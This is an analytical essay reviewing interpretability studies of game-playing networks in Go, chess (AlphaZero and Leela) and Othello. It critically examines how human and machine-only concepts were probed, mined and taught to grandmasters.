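*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) took its labels from comments that volunteer reviewers on a teaching site had written about roughly 10,000 Go games. It trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a given Go term. It compared two networks. One had learned to imitate recorded games and played at a good amateur level, and the other was ELF OpenGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play in the manner of AlphaGo Zero.

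They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the term above a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. For "pincer", an attack on a stone that approaches a corner, both networks reached 0.91. For "ko", a repeating capture, the imitating network reached 0.80 and the self-taught one 0.86. For "atari", a threat to capture, they reached only 0.69 and 0.73 respectively, although even beginners recognize it.

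The low score for atari shows how much a probe's score depends on its labels. Reviewers often don't mention an obvious threat, and they sometimes mention things that are not on the board. When Tomlin and colleagues used rules to detect simple patterns such as walls and eyes directly, the average AUC was 0.96 for the imitating network and 0.98 for the self-taught one, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms in comments. A researcher with only the comments might have concluded that the networks barely represented some of the most basic ideas in Go.

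The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97 across all terms, and the self-taught network scored slightly higher on most of them than the one that had copied people. This is good evidence that learning without people does not by itself remove human concepts, though a list of common Go terms could not show what else the stronger network had learned. The terms were easiest to read from the later layers of both networks. Scores for the chess concepts leveled off halfway through the network, but the Go results mean we should not assume that human concepts always stop getting easier to read in the deeper half.

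Stockfish allows a more direct comparison, because the engine has had both a hand-written evaluation and a neural network. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, probed the network and compared its judgements with the hand-written version's. They could identify and explain some of the main differences, so people could describe at least part of what the network added to the hand-written evaluation.

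### Inside a grandmaster-level transformer

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's training method. Its recent networks are transformers, the type of network used in modern language models, and they play at grandmaster level without any search. Their strength must therefore come from the network itself, so Leela is a good place to look for both concepts and calculation.

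Chess networks do some calculation of future moves. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), Jenner and colleagues showed in 2024 that particular parts of Leela's network support this look-ahead. Lin and colleagues found the same phenomenon with a different method and traced more of the steps that lead to it. McGrath and colleagues had seen a simpler form in AlphaZero, where probes for a threat of immediate checkmate kept improving all the way through the network.

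Learned look-ahead makes it harder to count the concepts that only machines have. If a network calculates the next few moves internally, some of its activations will represent intermediate results, such as where a piece will be two moves later. These could seem mysterious to someone studying only the current position, but a chess player would understand each one if told which future position it referred to.

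Lin and colleagues went further than earlier work by breaking down the computation of a whole Leela network, BT4. They trained replacements for its layers that do approximately the same job with a large set of features, few of which are active at once. One kind, the transcoder, replaces the parts of the network that process each square separately. The other, Lorsa, replaces attention, which moves information between squares. Both are related to the sparse autoencoder and find features without labels, although researchers debate how faithfully such tools represent a network.

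Three chess players looked at examples of each feature and rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently it responded to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, while the network's individual neurons averaged only 2.05. Much of the network's apparent strangeness therefore came from examining individual neurons instead of these features. The features that the players found consistent were also fairly simple, with average complexity ratings of 2.25 and 2.54 out of 5.

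Lin and colleagues then wrote down what some features seemed to detect and tested each reading with a rule. Precision is the share of a feature's activity that fits the rule, and recall is the share of cases covered by the rule in which the feature is active. This selection shows the range:

| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
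| An opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A square where the queens can be exchanged | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A check that forces the loss of a queen or rook | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A checkmate threat by the opposing queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The readings are nearly perfect for pieces and simple captures but much less accurate for tactics. The feature for checkmate threats by the queen is active in only a tenth of such threats, and a third of its activity falls outside the rule's definition of one. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to feature splitting, in which the network divides a human category into narrower ones. They also point out that their strict rules count weak, irrelevant activity as error. But a narrower category within "checkmate threat" could be a concept that players have no word for. Nobody has shown whether the narrower categories would help a player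 or are just a side effect of the tool.

In one position, White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, yet BT4 gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and slightly preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate to explained features that carry information from d3, where a white bishop stands, to h7, where the bishop supports the queen. When they strongly suppressed these features, the probability of the move fell to 0.7%. Another feature represents the squares that Black's rook defends. Copying its activity onto h7, as if the rook were guarding the pawn there, lowered the probability from 28.8% to 9.3%.

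White's own pawn on g2 had the strangest effect. It seems to have nothing to do with the checkmate, but removing it raised the probability of the checkmate to 91.7%. Switching off a single feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues traced the pawn's influence through further features for queen exchanges and threats along open files, and concluded that the network gave too much weight to defense. Every step they identified has a name in ordinary chess, even though it looks alien for a grandmaster-level program to give an immediate checkmate a lower probability because of a distant pawn. This is only one position, and they chose it because it could be explained in detail.

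Lin and colleagues found other features hard to explain, particularly dense features, which are active in a large share of positions and so have no obvious subject. They list possible causes: the network may be opaque at that point, the replacement layers may have introduced errors, a feature may need more than one dimension to describe, or people may be poor at seeing what a set of positions has in common. Their table of readings is a selection, so it does not show what share of BT4's features people can explain. In a harder position, where the network correctly found a sacrifice, the features they traced matched several considerations a grandmaster might mention but did not explicitly include the coordination of White's knights. A human concept can therefore be missing from the explanation of a move even when a human expert would approve of the move.

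### How Othello-GPT's code stopped looking alien

Unexplained activations can also become easy to explain once researchers look for the right concepts. Othello-GPT is a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who built it, tested whether it tracked which squares held black pieces and which held white ones. Linear probes for black and white worked poorly, but probes that used a small neural network instead of a linear formula worked well. This showed that the model had the information, but apparently in a complicated, nonlinear form.

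Neel Nanda and colleagues later trained linear probes to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of what color it was. These probes worked well. Othello-GPT recorded pieces primarily as "mine" or "theirs" rather than by color. This makes sense for a model that must predict moves for both players, since the same rules then apply on every turn.

A little algebra shows why the original probes had trouble. Let s be 1 if a piece belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The piece is black when s and t are equal and white when they differ. Suppose a linear probe computes

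score = p·s + q·t + b

and has to give a positive score to black pieces and a negative score to white ones. The two cases with black pieces have scores of p + q + b and −p − q + b, which add up to 2b, so b must be positive. The two cases with white pieces have scores of p − q + b and −p + q + b, which also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both. Yet the probe would work perfectly on Black's turns alone, or on White's turns alone.

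Othello-GPT's code for the board turned out to use a distinction that any child who plays board games understands, though before the second study someone could reasonably have taken it as evidence of an alien representation. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem in chess because they defined their concepts for "the playing side", but there may be similar problems that nobody has thought of. Othello-GPT was never a superhuman player, and one success doesn't mean that every strange code will turn out to be familiar. Still, a failed linear probe is poor evidence of a machine-only concept until researchers have tried several ways of framing the question.

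### What a probe can miss

Because probes need labels, McGrath and colleagues could not have used them to find a concept that nobody had programmed. Their positions also came from human games, while the boards in the Hex study were artificial. A concept that matters mainly in the positions AlphaZero reaches against itself would rarely come up in either kind of test. Methods that find features without labels, like those used on Leela, remove part of this limitation, but people still have to interpret the features.

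Pálsson (2024) reports in *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, a thesis on explaining game-playing programs, that how well probes detect a concept is only moderately correlated with how important the concept is to the program. Imbalance in AlphaZero clearly shows this mismatch. To test what a concept does, researchers can change the activations and see whether the moves change, as Lin and colleagues did. Neither McGrath and colleagues nor Lovering and colleagues did this, so their results are stronger evidence that human concepts are present than of what those concepts do.

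The choice of probe also matters. A linear probe can be too weak, as Othello-GPT shows, but a more powerful probe may itself calculate the concept from the raw position, so its success is little evidence about the network. Pálsson and Björnsson compared several kinds of probe on a world-class chess program because other researchers had questioned how reliable probing is.

Network activity that none of the tested human concepts explains could be noise, a familiar concept in a nonlinear code, an intermediate result of look-ahead or a machine-only concept. Noise should not recur when researchers retrain the network from a different starting point, and a familiar concept should become readable once they find the right terms, as happened in Othello. If a feature recurs, changes the program's moves and still fits no human description, a machine-only concept becomes a serious possibility. None of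 the probing studies has put a feature through all of these checks.

High scores need the same caution as low ones. An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation in Stockfish's score unpredicted, and even a much better match would not prove that the network has the human concept. It might have a similar concept that agrees with ours in nearly every position from human play and differs in the rest. That concept would pass as the human one in all these studies, and researchers would notice the difference only by looking at the positions where the two differ.

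## How new concepts were mined from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that nobody could label for a probe, so they used AlphaZero's tree search in place of a human labeler. There is usually a reason when the search chooses one line of play over another. They looked for directions in the network's activations that separate the chosen line from the rejected one, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. Filtering for teachability and novelty then removed more than 98% of the candidates. Four grandmasters later studied positions that illustrated some of the remaining concepts.

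*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* had left out AlphaZero's search. Schut and colleagues included it because they wanted to explain plans, which take several moves to unfold. They looked for dynamic concepts, which appear over a sequence of positions. The bishop pair is a static concept, because a single position is enough to recognize it.

### Choosing the positions and the layers

The search for concepts began with positions from AlphaZero's own games. Many of these positions reveal little because any strong player would make the same move. To find more informative ones, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates playing strength in chess. At that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% in a match, counting each draw as half a win. They kept the positions where the two versions' policies favored different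 moves.

If the stronger version has a concept that the weaker one lacks, it probably learned that concept late in training, after the basics, so the concept is likely to be complex. But some disagreements between the versions may not reflect any concept, just as different training runs preferred different but equally good replies in the Ruy Lopez. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that people may already know a concept that was learned late, so they added a separate test of novelty.

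To decide which layers to search, they passed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They then computed the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions in it. For example, the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have a rank of two, because the third is the sum of the first two and none of them reaches the third dimension. Using 17,184 positions, they found these ranks:

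| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (the raw position) | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned about 5% more directions than activations from human games. In layer 23, which belongs to the part that produces the policy, they spanned 3.5% more. The raw positions had almost the same rank in both sets of games, so Schut and colleagues concluded that greater variety on the board did not cause the difference. They searched both layers for new concepts.

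The paper informally describes rank as a proxy for the number of concepts, but it is a rough proxy because it counts directions without identifying them. The table would look the same even if human games reached thousands of directions that AlphaZero's games never do. There were more positions than dimensions, so the number of positions did not cap the rank. But positions from the same game resemble one another, and another sample of the same size might give a different rank. The table has one figure for each set and no range, so we can't tell whether a gap of 5% is larger than the usual variation between samples.

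### From a rejected line to a concept vector

For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a chosen rollout and many inferior ones, which have lower estimated values or fewer visits. Schut and colleagues distinguish three reasons why the program might choose one rollout over another. The chosen rollout may increase the presence of a concept, such as piece activity. It may avoid something, such as the loss of a piece. Or the choice may be arbitrary because the two rollouts are about equally good. To exclude arbitrary choices, the researchers ignored pairs of rollouts with similar values and visit counts.

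They then looked for a vector v that scores the chosen line at least as high as the inferior line at every step:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T.

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for the inferior line, and T is the depth of the rollout. If the concept is something the chosen line avoids, the inequality is reversed, which only flips the sign of v. If the concept matters only to the player choosing the plan, the researchers compared every second position.

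Comparing the chosen line with only one alternative leaves a huge number of possible vectors. Schut and colleagues therefore added inferior lines that follow the chosen line for at least one move before branching off. The last of these branches off five moves before the end of the rollout, so that every comparison covers a reasonably long sequence. Each additional line rules out some vectors and makes it less likely that v reflects noise or a mixture of unrelated things.

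They then choose the remaining vector whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. This sets most weights to zero, as with the probes for human concepts, which fits the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has only three activations, and that the chosen line differs from the inferior line by (2, 1, 0) after one move and by (1, 3, −1) after two. The vector v = (0.4, 0.2, 0) gives the chosen line an advantage of exactly 1 at both steps. No vector with a smaller sum of absolute weights gives an advantage that large at both. The third activation gets no weight because any weight on it would increase that sum.

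This example requires an advantage of at least 1, whereas the published inequalities only require that the chosen line not score lower. Taken literally, they allow a useless solution in which every weight is zero. Both lines then score zero at every step, and the sum of the weights is as small as it can be. Requiring the chosen line to score strictly higher would leave no smallest solution, because halving any working vector gives a smaller one that also works. The usual remedies are to require a minimum advantage, as in the example, or to fix the length of v.

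In the appendix to their preprint, Schut and colleagues say they solved the problem with cvxpy, a standard software package, but they do not mention either remedy or any other. They presumably used one, since a zero vector would make every position an example of every concept. Anyone repeating the work has to guess which one, and different remedies can produce different vectors.

Finding a vector is also weak evidence of a concept. For a rollout ten moves deep, the method produces at most about 60 inequalities, while a vector in layer 19 has 16,384 weights. With so many weights, some vector will almost always satisfy the inequalities, whatever made AlphaZero choose the line. Schut and colleagues say that some or many of their candidates represent known concepts or apply only to a single position. A candidate might also just track how well a player is doing overall, which would tend to favor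 the chosen line in any position. Any evidence that a candidate is a concept has to come from the later tests.

### A check on labeled concepts

Schut and colleagues first checked the optimization on labeled static concepts. In this version, v must give a score of zero or more to each of many positions known to contain the concept. They report that the method needed little data to find high-quality vectors.

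This check shows that the optimization can recover a direction when someone already knows that the concept exists and which positions contain it. Finding a new concept is harder because the program's preference between two lines replaces the labels, and nobody knows in advance whether one concept explains that preference. The check would have exposed a method that failed even on familiar concepts, but it doesn't measure how often a vector mined from the search corresponds to a real concept.

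### Teaching a weaker network

The teachability filter follows from defining a concept as something one agent can pass on to another. To apply it, Schut and colleagues first collected prototypes of each candidate concept, meaning positions whose best line of play exemplifies the concept. They ran AlphaZero's search on a set of positions and kept those in which v scored the chosen line at least as high as an inferior line at every step.

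Some positions will pass this test by luck. If the steps were independent coin tosses, an irrelevant vector would pass ten of them about once in a thousand tries. The actual rate must be higher, because successive positions in a line of play have most of their pieces on the same squares, so a vector that favors the chosen line at one step will probably favor it at the next.

The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero. It had to understand chess without knowing the concept, and Schut and colleagues measured this by how often its most probable move matched that of the fully trained network, the teacher. They chose the latest checkpoint that agreed with the teacher on less than 20% of the prototypes. They divided the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and adjusted the student to reduce

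loss = Σ KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x)),

where the sum runs over the training prototypes x, and πₜ and πₛ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each move. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows when the student gives little probability to moves that the teacher favors. Finally, they measured how often the two networks agreed on the test prototypes, which the student had not seen.

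The student never receives the vector v, which is used only to select the prototype positions. If learning the teacher's answers for some prototypes helps the student with new ones, the prototypes probably have something in common, but the student may not represent it in the same way as AlphaZero.

A student might also improve just because a stronger player is teaching it. To control for this, Schut and colleagues trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games that also involved meaningful plans. The published curves are for a student from 16,000 steps into training, and they show that it learned to handle new prototypes faster when trained on prototypes than on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student did as well on the concept as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

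However, even on random positions, the students trained on prototypes improved more than those trained on random positions. If the prototypes taught only one concept, the benefit should be concentrated in positions where that concept matters. A general benefit suggests that the prototypes are partly just better training material. That would make sense if they came from the positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagree, since such positions are probably harder than average. Schut and colleagues state that a random vector would lead to no improvement. Training students on prototypes selected by random vectors from the same pool would test this claim well, because it would hold the difficulty of the positions roughly constant.

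The student's level also limits what the test can show. In the earlier study of AlphaZero's training, Kramnik found that the program still evaluated material crudely after 16,000 steps. If the two studies count steps in the same way, many ideas in an ordinary chess book would be new to this student. Its progress is therefore evidence that AlphaZero can pass on whatever the prototypes have in common, but not that people lack it.

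### What the 97.6% measures

For the teachability filter, Schut and colleagues chose as the student the latest checkpoint that agreed with the teacher on less than 20% of the prototypes, "resulting in 97.6% of the concepts being filtered out". Because they attribute the figure to this choice of student, it should not be read as the share of AlphaZero's concepts that another network could not learn.

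The most natural reading is that these candidates had no suitable student. An untrained network would always fall below 20%, because it would agree with AlphaZero only by luck, but it would not understand chess. Even the weakest checkpoint that did understand chess probably agreed with AlphaZero on at least 20% of the prototypes for most candidates. If so, Schut and colleagues dropped these candidates before any teaching, because the program had already learned much of what they involve early in training.

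They give no separate figure for candidates that had a suitable student but could not be taught, so the 97.6% can't be used to estimate how common unlearnable concepts are. If the natural reading is right, it mainly suggests that most directions that fit a line of play are unremarkable.

The novelty filter removed another 27.1% of the candidates that were left. Together, the two filters kept about 1.7% of the original candidates.

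### The novelty score

The novelty filter tests whether a concept vector is easier to build out of directions from AlphaZero's games than out of directions from human games. For each set of games, Schut and colleagues used a standard technique called singular value decomposition to turn the activations into a list of perpendicular directions, starting with those that account for most of the activations. They took k directions from each list and calculated

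novelty(v) = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²,

where uᵢʰ are the directions from human games, uᵢᵃ are those from AlphaZero's games, and both sums run from 1 to k. The first term is the squared error that remains after choosing the weights βᵢ to reconstruct v as well as possible from the human directions. The second is the error that remains after doing the same with AlphaZero's directions and the weights γᵢ.

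Suppose a three-dimensional space has axis directions e₁, e₂ and e₃, and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the human directions are e₁ and e₂, they can reproduce the 0.6 but not the 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. If AlphaZero's directions are e₁ and e₃, they reproduce v with an error of 0. The novelty of v is therefore 0.64 − 0 = 0.64.

The result depends on k. Suppose human games vary along e₃, but so little that e₃ comes third in their list of directions. With k = 2 the score is still 0.64, but with k = 3 it falls to zero. When k is small, the score measures whether a direction is prominent in human games, so a direction that is present but rare can look new. Schut and colleagues tried a range of values for k and accepted a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error than the human directions at every value. They did not set k to the full rank because this would have given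 AlphaZero's games an advantage.

A vector passes this rule if AlphaZero's directions reconstruct it even slightly better than the human directions every time, so it can pass even when the human directions reconstruct it almost perfectly. Although 27.1% of the vectors failed, this doesn't show how novel the rest were.

AlphaZero's games also have an advantage, because Schut and colleagues derived the vectors from positions in those games and the search that followed. We should expect such vectors to fit AlphaZero's games somewhat better, even when the concept is old. Researchers could measure this bias by mining vectors from grandmasters' games with the same method and counting how many pass as new, or by calculating the score for concepts that people certainly have, such as the bishop pair.

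### Why human games are a poor measure of human knowledge

Schut and colleagues define novelty as information that human chess games do not contain. They then infer that what is missing from the games is also missing from human knowledge (M−H), but the score does not justify this inference. The positions from human games pass through AlphaZero's network, so the activations describe how AlphaZero processes those positions, not what the players were thinking. The score can only show which directions in AlphaZero's network are reached by positions from human games.

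Judging novelty by comparison with human games can make familiar knowledge look new. Every grandmaster knows how to checkmate a lone king with a bishop and a knight, but this ending hardly ever occurs in their games. Strong players also resign when they are clearly lost, so much of what they know about winning won positions never appears in their games. People also avoid some positions because they understand them well enough to know they are bad. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero's games are longer than human ones, but respond that the raw positions from its games did not have a higher rank. However, two sets of positions can have the same rank and still come from different phases of the game.

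The filter may also have wrongly rejected some concepts that people lack. For example, the position in which AlphaZero withdraws its queen to c1 could arise in a game between two grandmasters, neither of whom sees the point of the retreat. AlphaZero's network would still represent whatever makes the retreat strong, so the direction would count as present in human games.

The novelty score also fits poorly with Schut and colleagues' description of the concepts, which they say often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of chess. Suppose directions from human games can reproduce one direction for provoking a weakness and another for sacrificing the queen. They can then reproduce any weighted sum of the two exactly, so with enough directions included, the sum's novelty score cannot be above zero. A high score should therefore indicate that a concept is not such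 a sum. Either the familiar descriptions leave out what is new, or the score reflects something other than the idea described.

A positive novelty score is therefore best treated as a reason to show a concept to strong players. Their first attempts at its prototypes are more direct evidence of what people know than their recorded games are.

### What one mined concept looks like

One concept that passed both filters covers the puzzle in which AlphaZero lures Black's pawn to h6 before giving up its queen. In another, quite different prototype of the same concept, White's king is on b1 and AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move to d2. Five moves later in one continuation, it offers its b-pawn by pushing it to b4, in front of its own king. Players normally avoid this because it exposes the king and loses a pawn, but here it gains space and opens the position when Black is badly placed to respond.

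Both plans start with a quiet move that improves a piece and lead to an unusual sacrifice for long-term gain. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two have in common, or why the shared element should count as a separate concept. AlphaZero may be responding to something chess players have no word for, or the vector may have grouped positions whose plans succeed for different reasons. The students' general improvement makes the second possibility harder to rule out.

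To learn more about the concept, Schut and colleagues built a graph linking the mined vectors to vectors for labeled concepts, some from Stockfish and some from chess strategy. A link's strength depends on how closely two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The concept behind these two puzzles had positive links to space for White and to recapturing pieces, which suggests that the plan gains space and that White may win material back later.

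These links are useful clues, but they describe the concept only through related concepts that people already know. Many ordinary plans also gain space and win back material. A player who knew only the links could not predict the queen move to d2, so the links don't identify what AlphaZero had found that people had missed.

### Other limits of the search

The method can find only concepts represented as linear directions, so it can miss a simple idea that is encoded in an unexpected way, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT did. It also favors vectors with few nonzero weights, so it is likely to miss concepts that combine thousands of weak cues, which are concepts people are especially unlikely to have.

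Each optimization also produces a single concept for a plan, though Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may involve several. If AlphaZero chose a line because it both restrained a knight and prepared an attack, the method would return one vector for both reasons. That vector could look new only because it combined two known ideas, and its prototypes might seem to have little in common.

Schut and colleagues searched layers 19 and 23 because AlphaZero's games had the higher rank there, and then scored novelty by comparing the same two kinds of games in those layers. The rank comparison and the novelty score are therefore not independent evidence. Layer 23 is also in the part of the network that produces the policy, so a vector found there might partly represent a preference for certain moves rather than the reason for it.

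*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applied the idea of dynamic concepts to Leela Chess Zero. It used a sparse autoencoder designed to find features that distinguish one set of activations from another, instead of solving for one vector at a time. This could help with plans with more than one reason behind them, since an autoencoder can represent a position with several features. The paper also included automated checks that the features were relevant.

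Another advantage of Leela is that it is open to everyone. Schut and colleagues published the prototypes they showed the grandmasters, but AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so researchers outside Google cannot repeat the original search. They could use Leela to mine concepts with different remedies for the zero vector, score the novelty of familiar concepts, and check whether separately trained networks produce the same new concepts.

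## Whether people can learn the mined concepts

The teachability filter showed only that a weaker network could learn from AlphaZero. To test whether people could, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Gukesh has since become world champion, and Hou is a former women's world champion. An idea that is new to players this strong is probably new to everyone else.

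All four players found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions than before. They probably learned something, but the experiment cannot show that they learned the concepts it was meant to teach.

### The three-phase experiment

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. In phase 1, they chose a move in four puzzles per concept. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred. In phase 3, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to phase 1 or phase 3 at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. They gave no verbal explanation and never labeled the concept behind a puzzle, so the players had to work out what the examples had in common.

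| Grandmaster | Correct in phase 1 | Correct in phase 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +1 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +11 |

The overall share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. The published results don't link players' names to their scores. Players' gains did not correlate with their ratings. The last player's result is slightly inconsistent. The paper gives the gain as 6 percentage points, which fits a final score of 7 out of 16, but 7 out of 15 would be a gain of 9 points.

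Each player studied a different set of concepts, 13 in total. Scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. The 2023 preprint and the 2025 journal article report the same experiment, so they count as one result.

### A bishop move that provokes a weakness

One grandmaster went from zero to two out of four on the concept that includes the bishop move to g5. In that puzzle, the grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3, while AlphaZero first played it to g5 to lure Black's pawn to h6. The difference matters if Black castles. White then captures a knight on d4, Black's pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes the pawn. Black's other knight moves from f6 to g4, which opens a line from Black's bishop on g7 to the queen. White ignores the threat and captures the knight with the h-pawn. Black takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures.

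White now has a bishop and a knight for the queen. The h-pawn has also left its file, which opens a path towards the weakened pawn on h6.

But Schut and colleagues also published the line AlphaZero rated best for both sides, and it contains no queen sacrifice. Black exchanges a pair of knights before pushing the pawn to h6, and White ends up slightly better. The provocation works partly because the sacrifice is possible.

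After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever for different reasons. With the pawn on h6, Black's plan of advancing the f-pawn is less attractive, and White can use the h6 pawn as a "hook", a target that helps open lines when White's own pawns advance. Both are ordinary chess ideas. The comment shows that the grandmaster understood why the move was good, but it leaves out the sacrifice that Schut and colleagues consider potentially new.

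The two phase 3 puzzles that this player solved are also less exotic, and neither solution depends on an unusual sacrifice. In one, White moves a bishop to b3 to force a black rook into a passive position before starting play on the other side of the board. Like the move to g5, this makes the opponent concede something first. In the other, Black moves a bishop to c6 to discourage an advance by White's f-pawn. Chess players call this prophylaxis, and grandmasters do it all the time.

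Two correct answers out of four are also weak evidence on their own. The four players averaged 25% correct in phase 1. A player who had that chance on each puzzle and learned nothing would still get at least two out of four right about 26% of the time.

Another player also improved by two puzzles on a concept that involves controlling the center with unconventional maneuvers. In phase 3, this player found AlphaZero's first move, a knight move that prepares a pawn advance, but missed a later part of the plan, in which White's other knight returns to its starting square. The answer counted as correct because only the first move was scored, so a correct answer does not always mean that the player saw the whole plan.

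### A concept that one grandmaster did not learn

Schut and colleagues also describe a concept that they think a grandmaster failed to learn. It involves gaining space and playing for a long-term advantage with less material than the opponent.

In the phase 1 puzzle, White is a pawn down, and the grandmaster correctly pushed the g-pawn. AlphaZero's plan was to keep advancing slowly on that side of the board, with the queen behind the pawns, because Black had no active moves. The grandmaster understood the general plan but missed the supporting queen move to g2. The grandmaster later summed up AlphaZero's reasoning as "compensation" and "zero counterplay", both standard terms.

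In phase 3, AlphaZero again played on without winning back the missing material and advanced its a-pawn. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could move a rook to c5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero's search rates the rook as misplaced there. The a-pawn continues to a6, where it weakens Black's pawns, while White's king stays in the center.

So the grandmaster saw the move and the main reply, but judged the resulting position differently. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to material and king safety than AlphaZero does, and that they may need more examples to learn this concept. A failure after four examples does not show that people can't learn a concept, especially when the player could already explain part of it.

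### How strong the statistics are

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The standard error measures how much the average would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment. An average seven times its standard error would be very strong evidence that the gain was not due to chance.

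The average is correct, since 11 extra puzzles divided by 13 concepts is 0.85. But the standard error does not match a recalculation from the counts in the published breakdown.

Eight concepts rose, three stayed level and two fell. The gains vary least if the two that fell lost only one puzzle each. The other eight must then have gained 13 puzzles between them to give a total of 11. The most even way to divide these is for five concepts to gain two puzzles and three to gain one. The squares of all 13 changes add up to 25, so

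variance = (25 − 11²/13) / 12 ≈ 1.31,

standard error = √(1.31 / 13) ≈ 0.32.

Any other set of whole-number changes that fits the breakdown gives a larger standard error. A standard error near 0.12 would require something like eleven concepts gaining exactly one puzzle and two staying the same, which contradicts the report that two concepts fell. The true standard error is therefore at least about 0.3, and the average gain is at most 2.7 times its standard error.

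In the best case, this is still significant at the usual 5% level. But if scores on the two concepts that fell had dropped by two puzzles each instead of one, the standard error would be at least 0.42 and the result would no longer be significant. Counting only how many concepts rose or fell gives the study less support. If each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

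These calculations treat the concepts as independent, although each player's results cover three or four of them. A player who was tired in phase 1 or unusually focused in phase 3 would have shifted several results at once. With only four players, this is hard to rule out. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small because they chose world experts, and describe the study as a proof of concept that needs a larger follow-up.

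### What else could explain the gain

Even if the gain was not due to chance, the players may have learned something more general than the concepts. The study had no control group, such as grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The student networks improved in general after training on prototypes, which is a reason to expect a general effect in people too.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves of any kind. They reply that top players are arguably harder to prime than weaker ones because they already search routinely for moves that aren't obvious. This is reasonable, but it fits poorly with phase 1, in which the players missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves and often chose natural ones. They could easily have learned from a dozen solutions that the expected answer was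 likely to be a quiet move, a retreat or a slow plan.

The experiment could have tested this explanation without recruiting anyone else. The grandmasters had studied different concepts, so each could also have tried new puzzles from another player's set. If they had improved just as much on concepts they had not studied, the cause would have been a general change in how they approached the puzzles.

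Another problem is that the players solved different puzzles before and after studying the solutions, because they could have solved repeated puzzles from memory. Random assignment keeps the later puzzles from being systematically easier, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could still have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues list variation in puzzle difficulty as one factor that may have influenced the results.

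The scoring rule could have distorted the results in either direction. In phase 3, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another. The researchers call this "overthinking" and suspect that the players had learned the concept but fell back on familiar strategies. If so, the scores understate what the players learned.

However, some of AlphaZero's moves were not better than the alternatives. In one position, it forced an immediate draw by pushing a pawn to g4. The grandmaster said many moves lead to a draw and that this one was the worst in practice, because it gives the opponent no chance to go wrong. In another, AlphaZero moved a rook to d1, while the grandmaster wanted to move the rook or king to e1. Schut and colleagues admit that this puzzle was not instructive, because several moves were viable.

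Puzzles with several equally good moves lower the score in both phases, so they do not create a gain by themselves. But if players learn which of those moves AlphaZero tends to choose, their scores rise without their getting better at chess. Scoring each move by how much it reduces the chances of winning would avoid this problem.

One participant, Kramnik, had already studied matches between versions of AlphaZero for the earlier work on how it acquired chess knowledge. If this affected the gain, it probably made it smaller, because he may already have known some of AlphaZero's ideas in phase 1.

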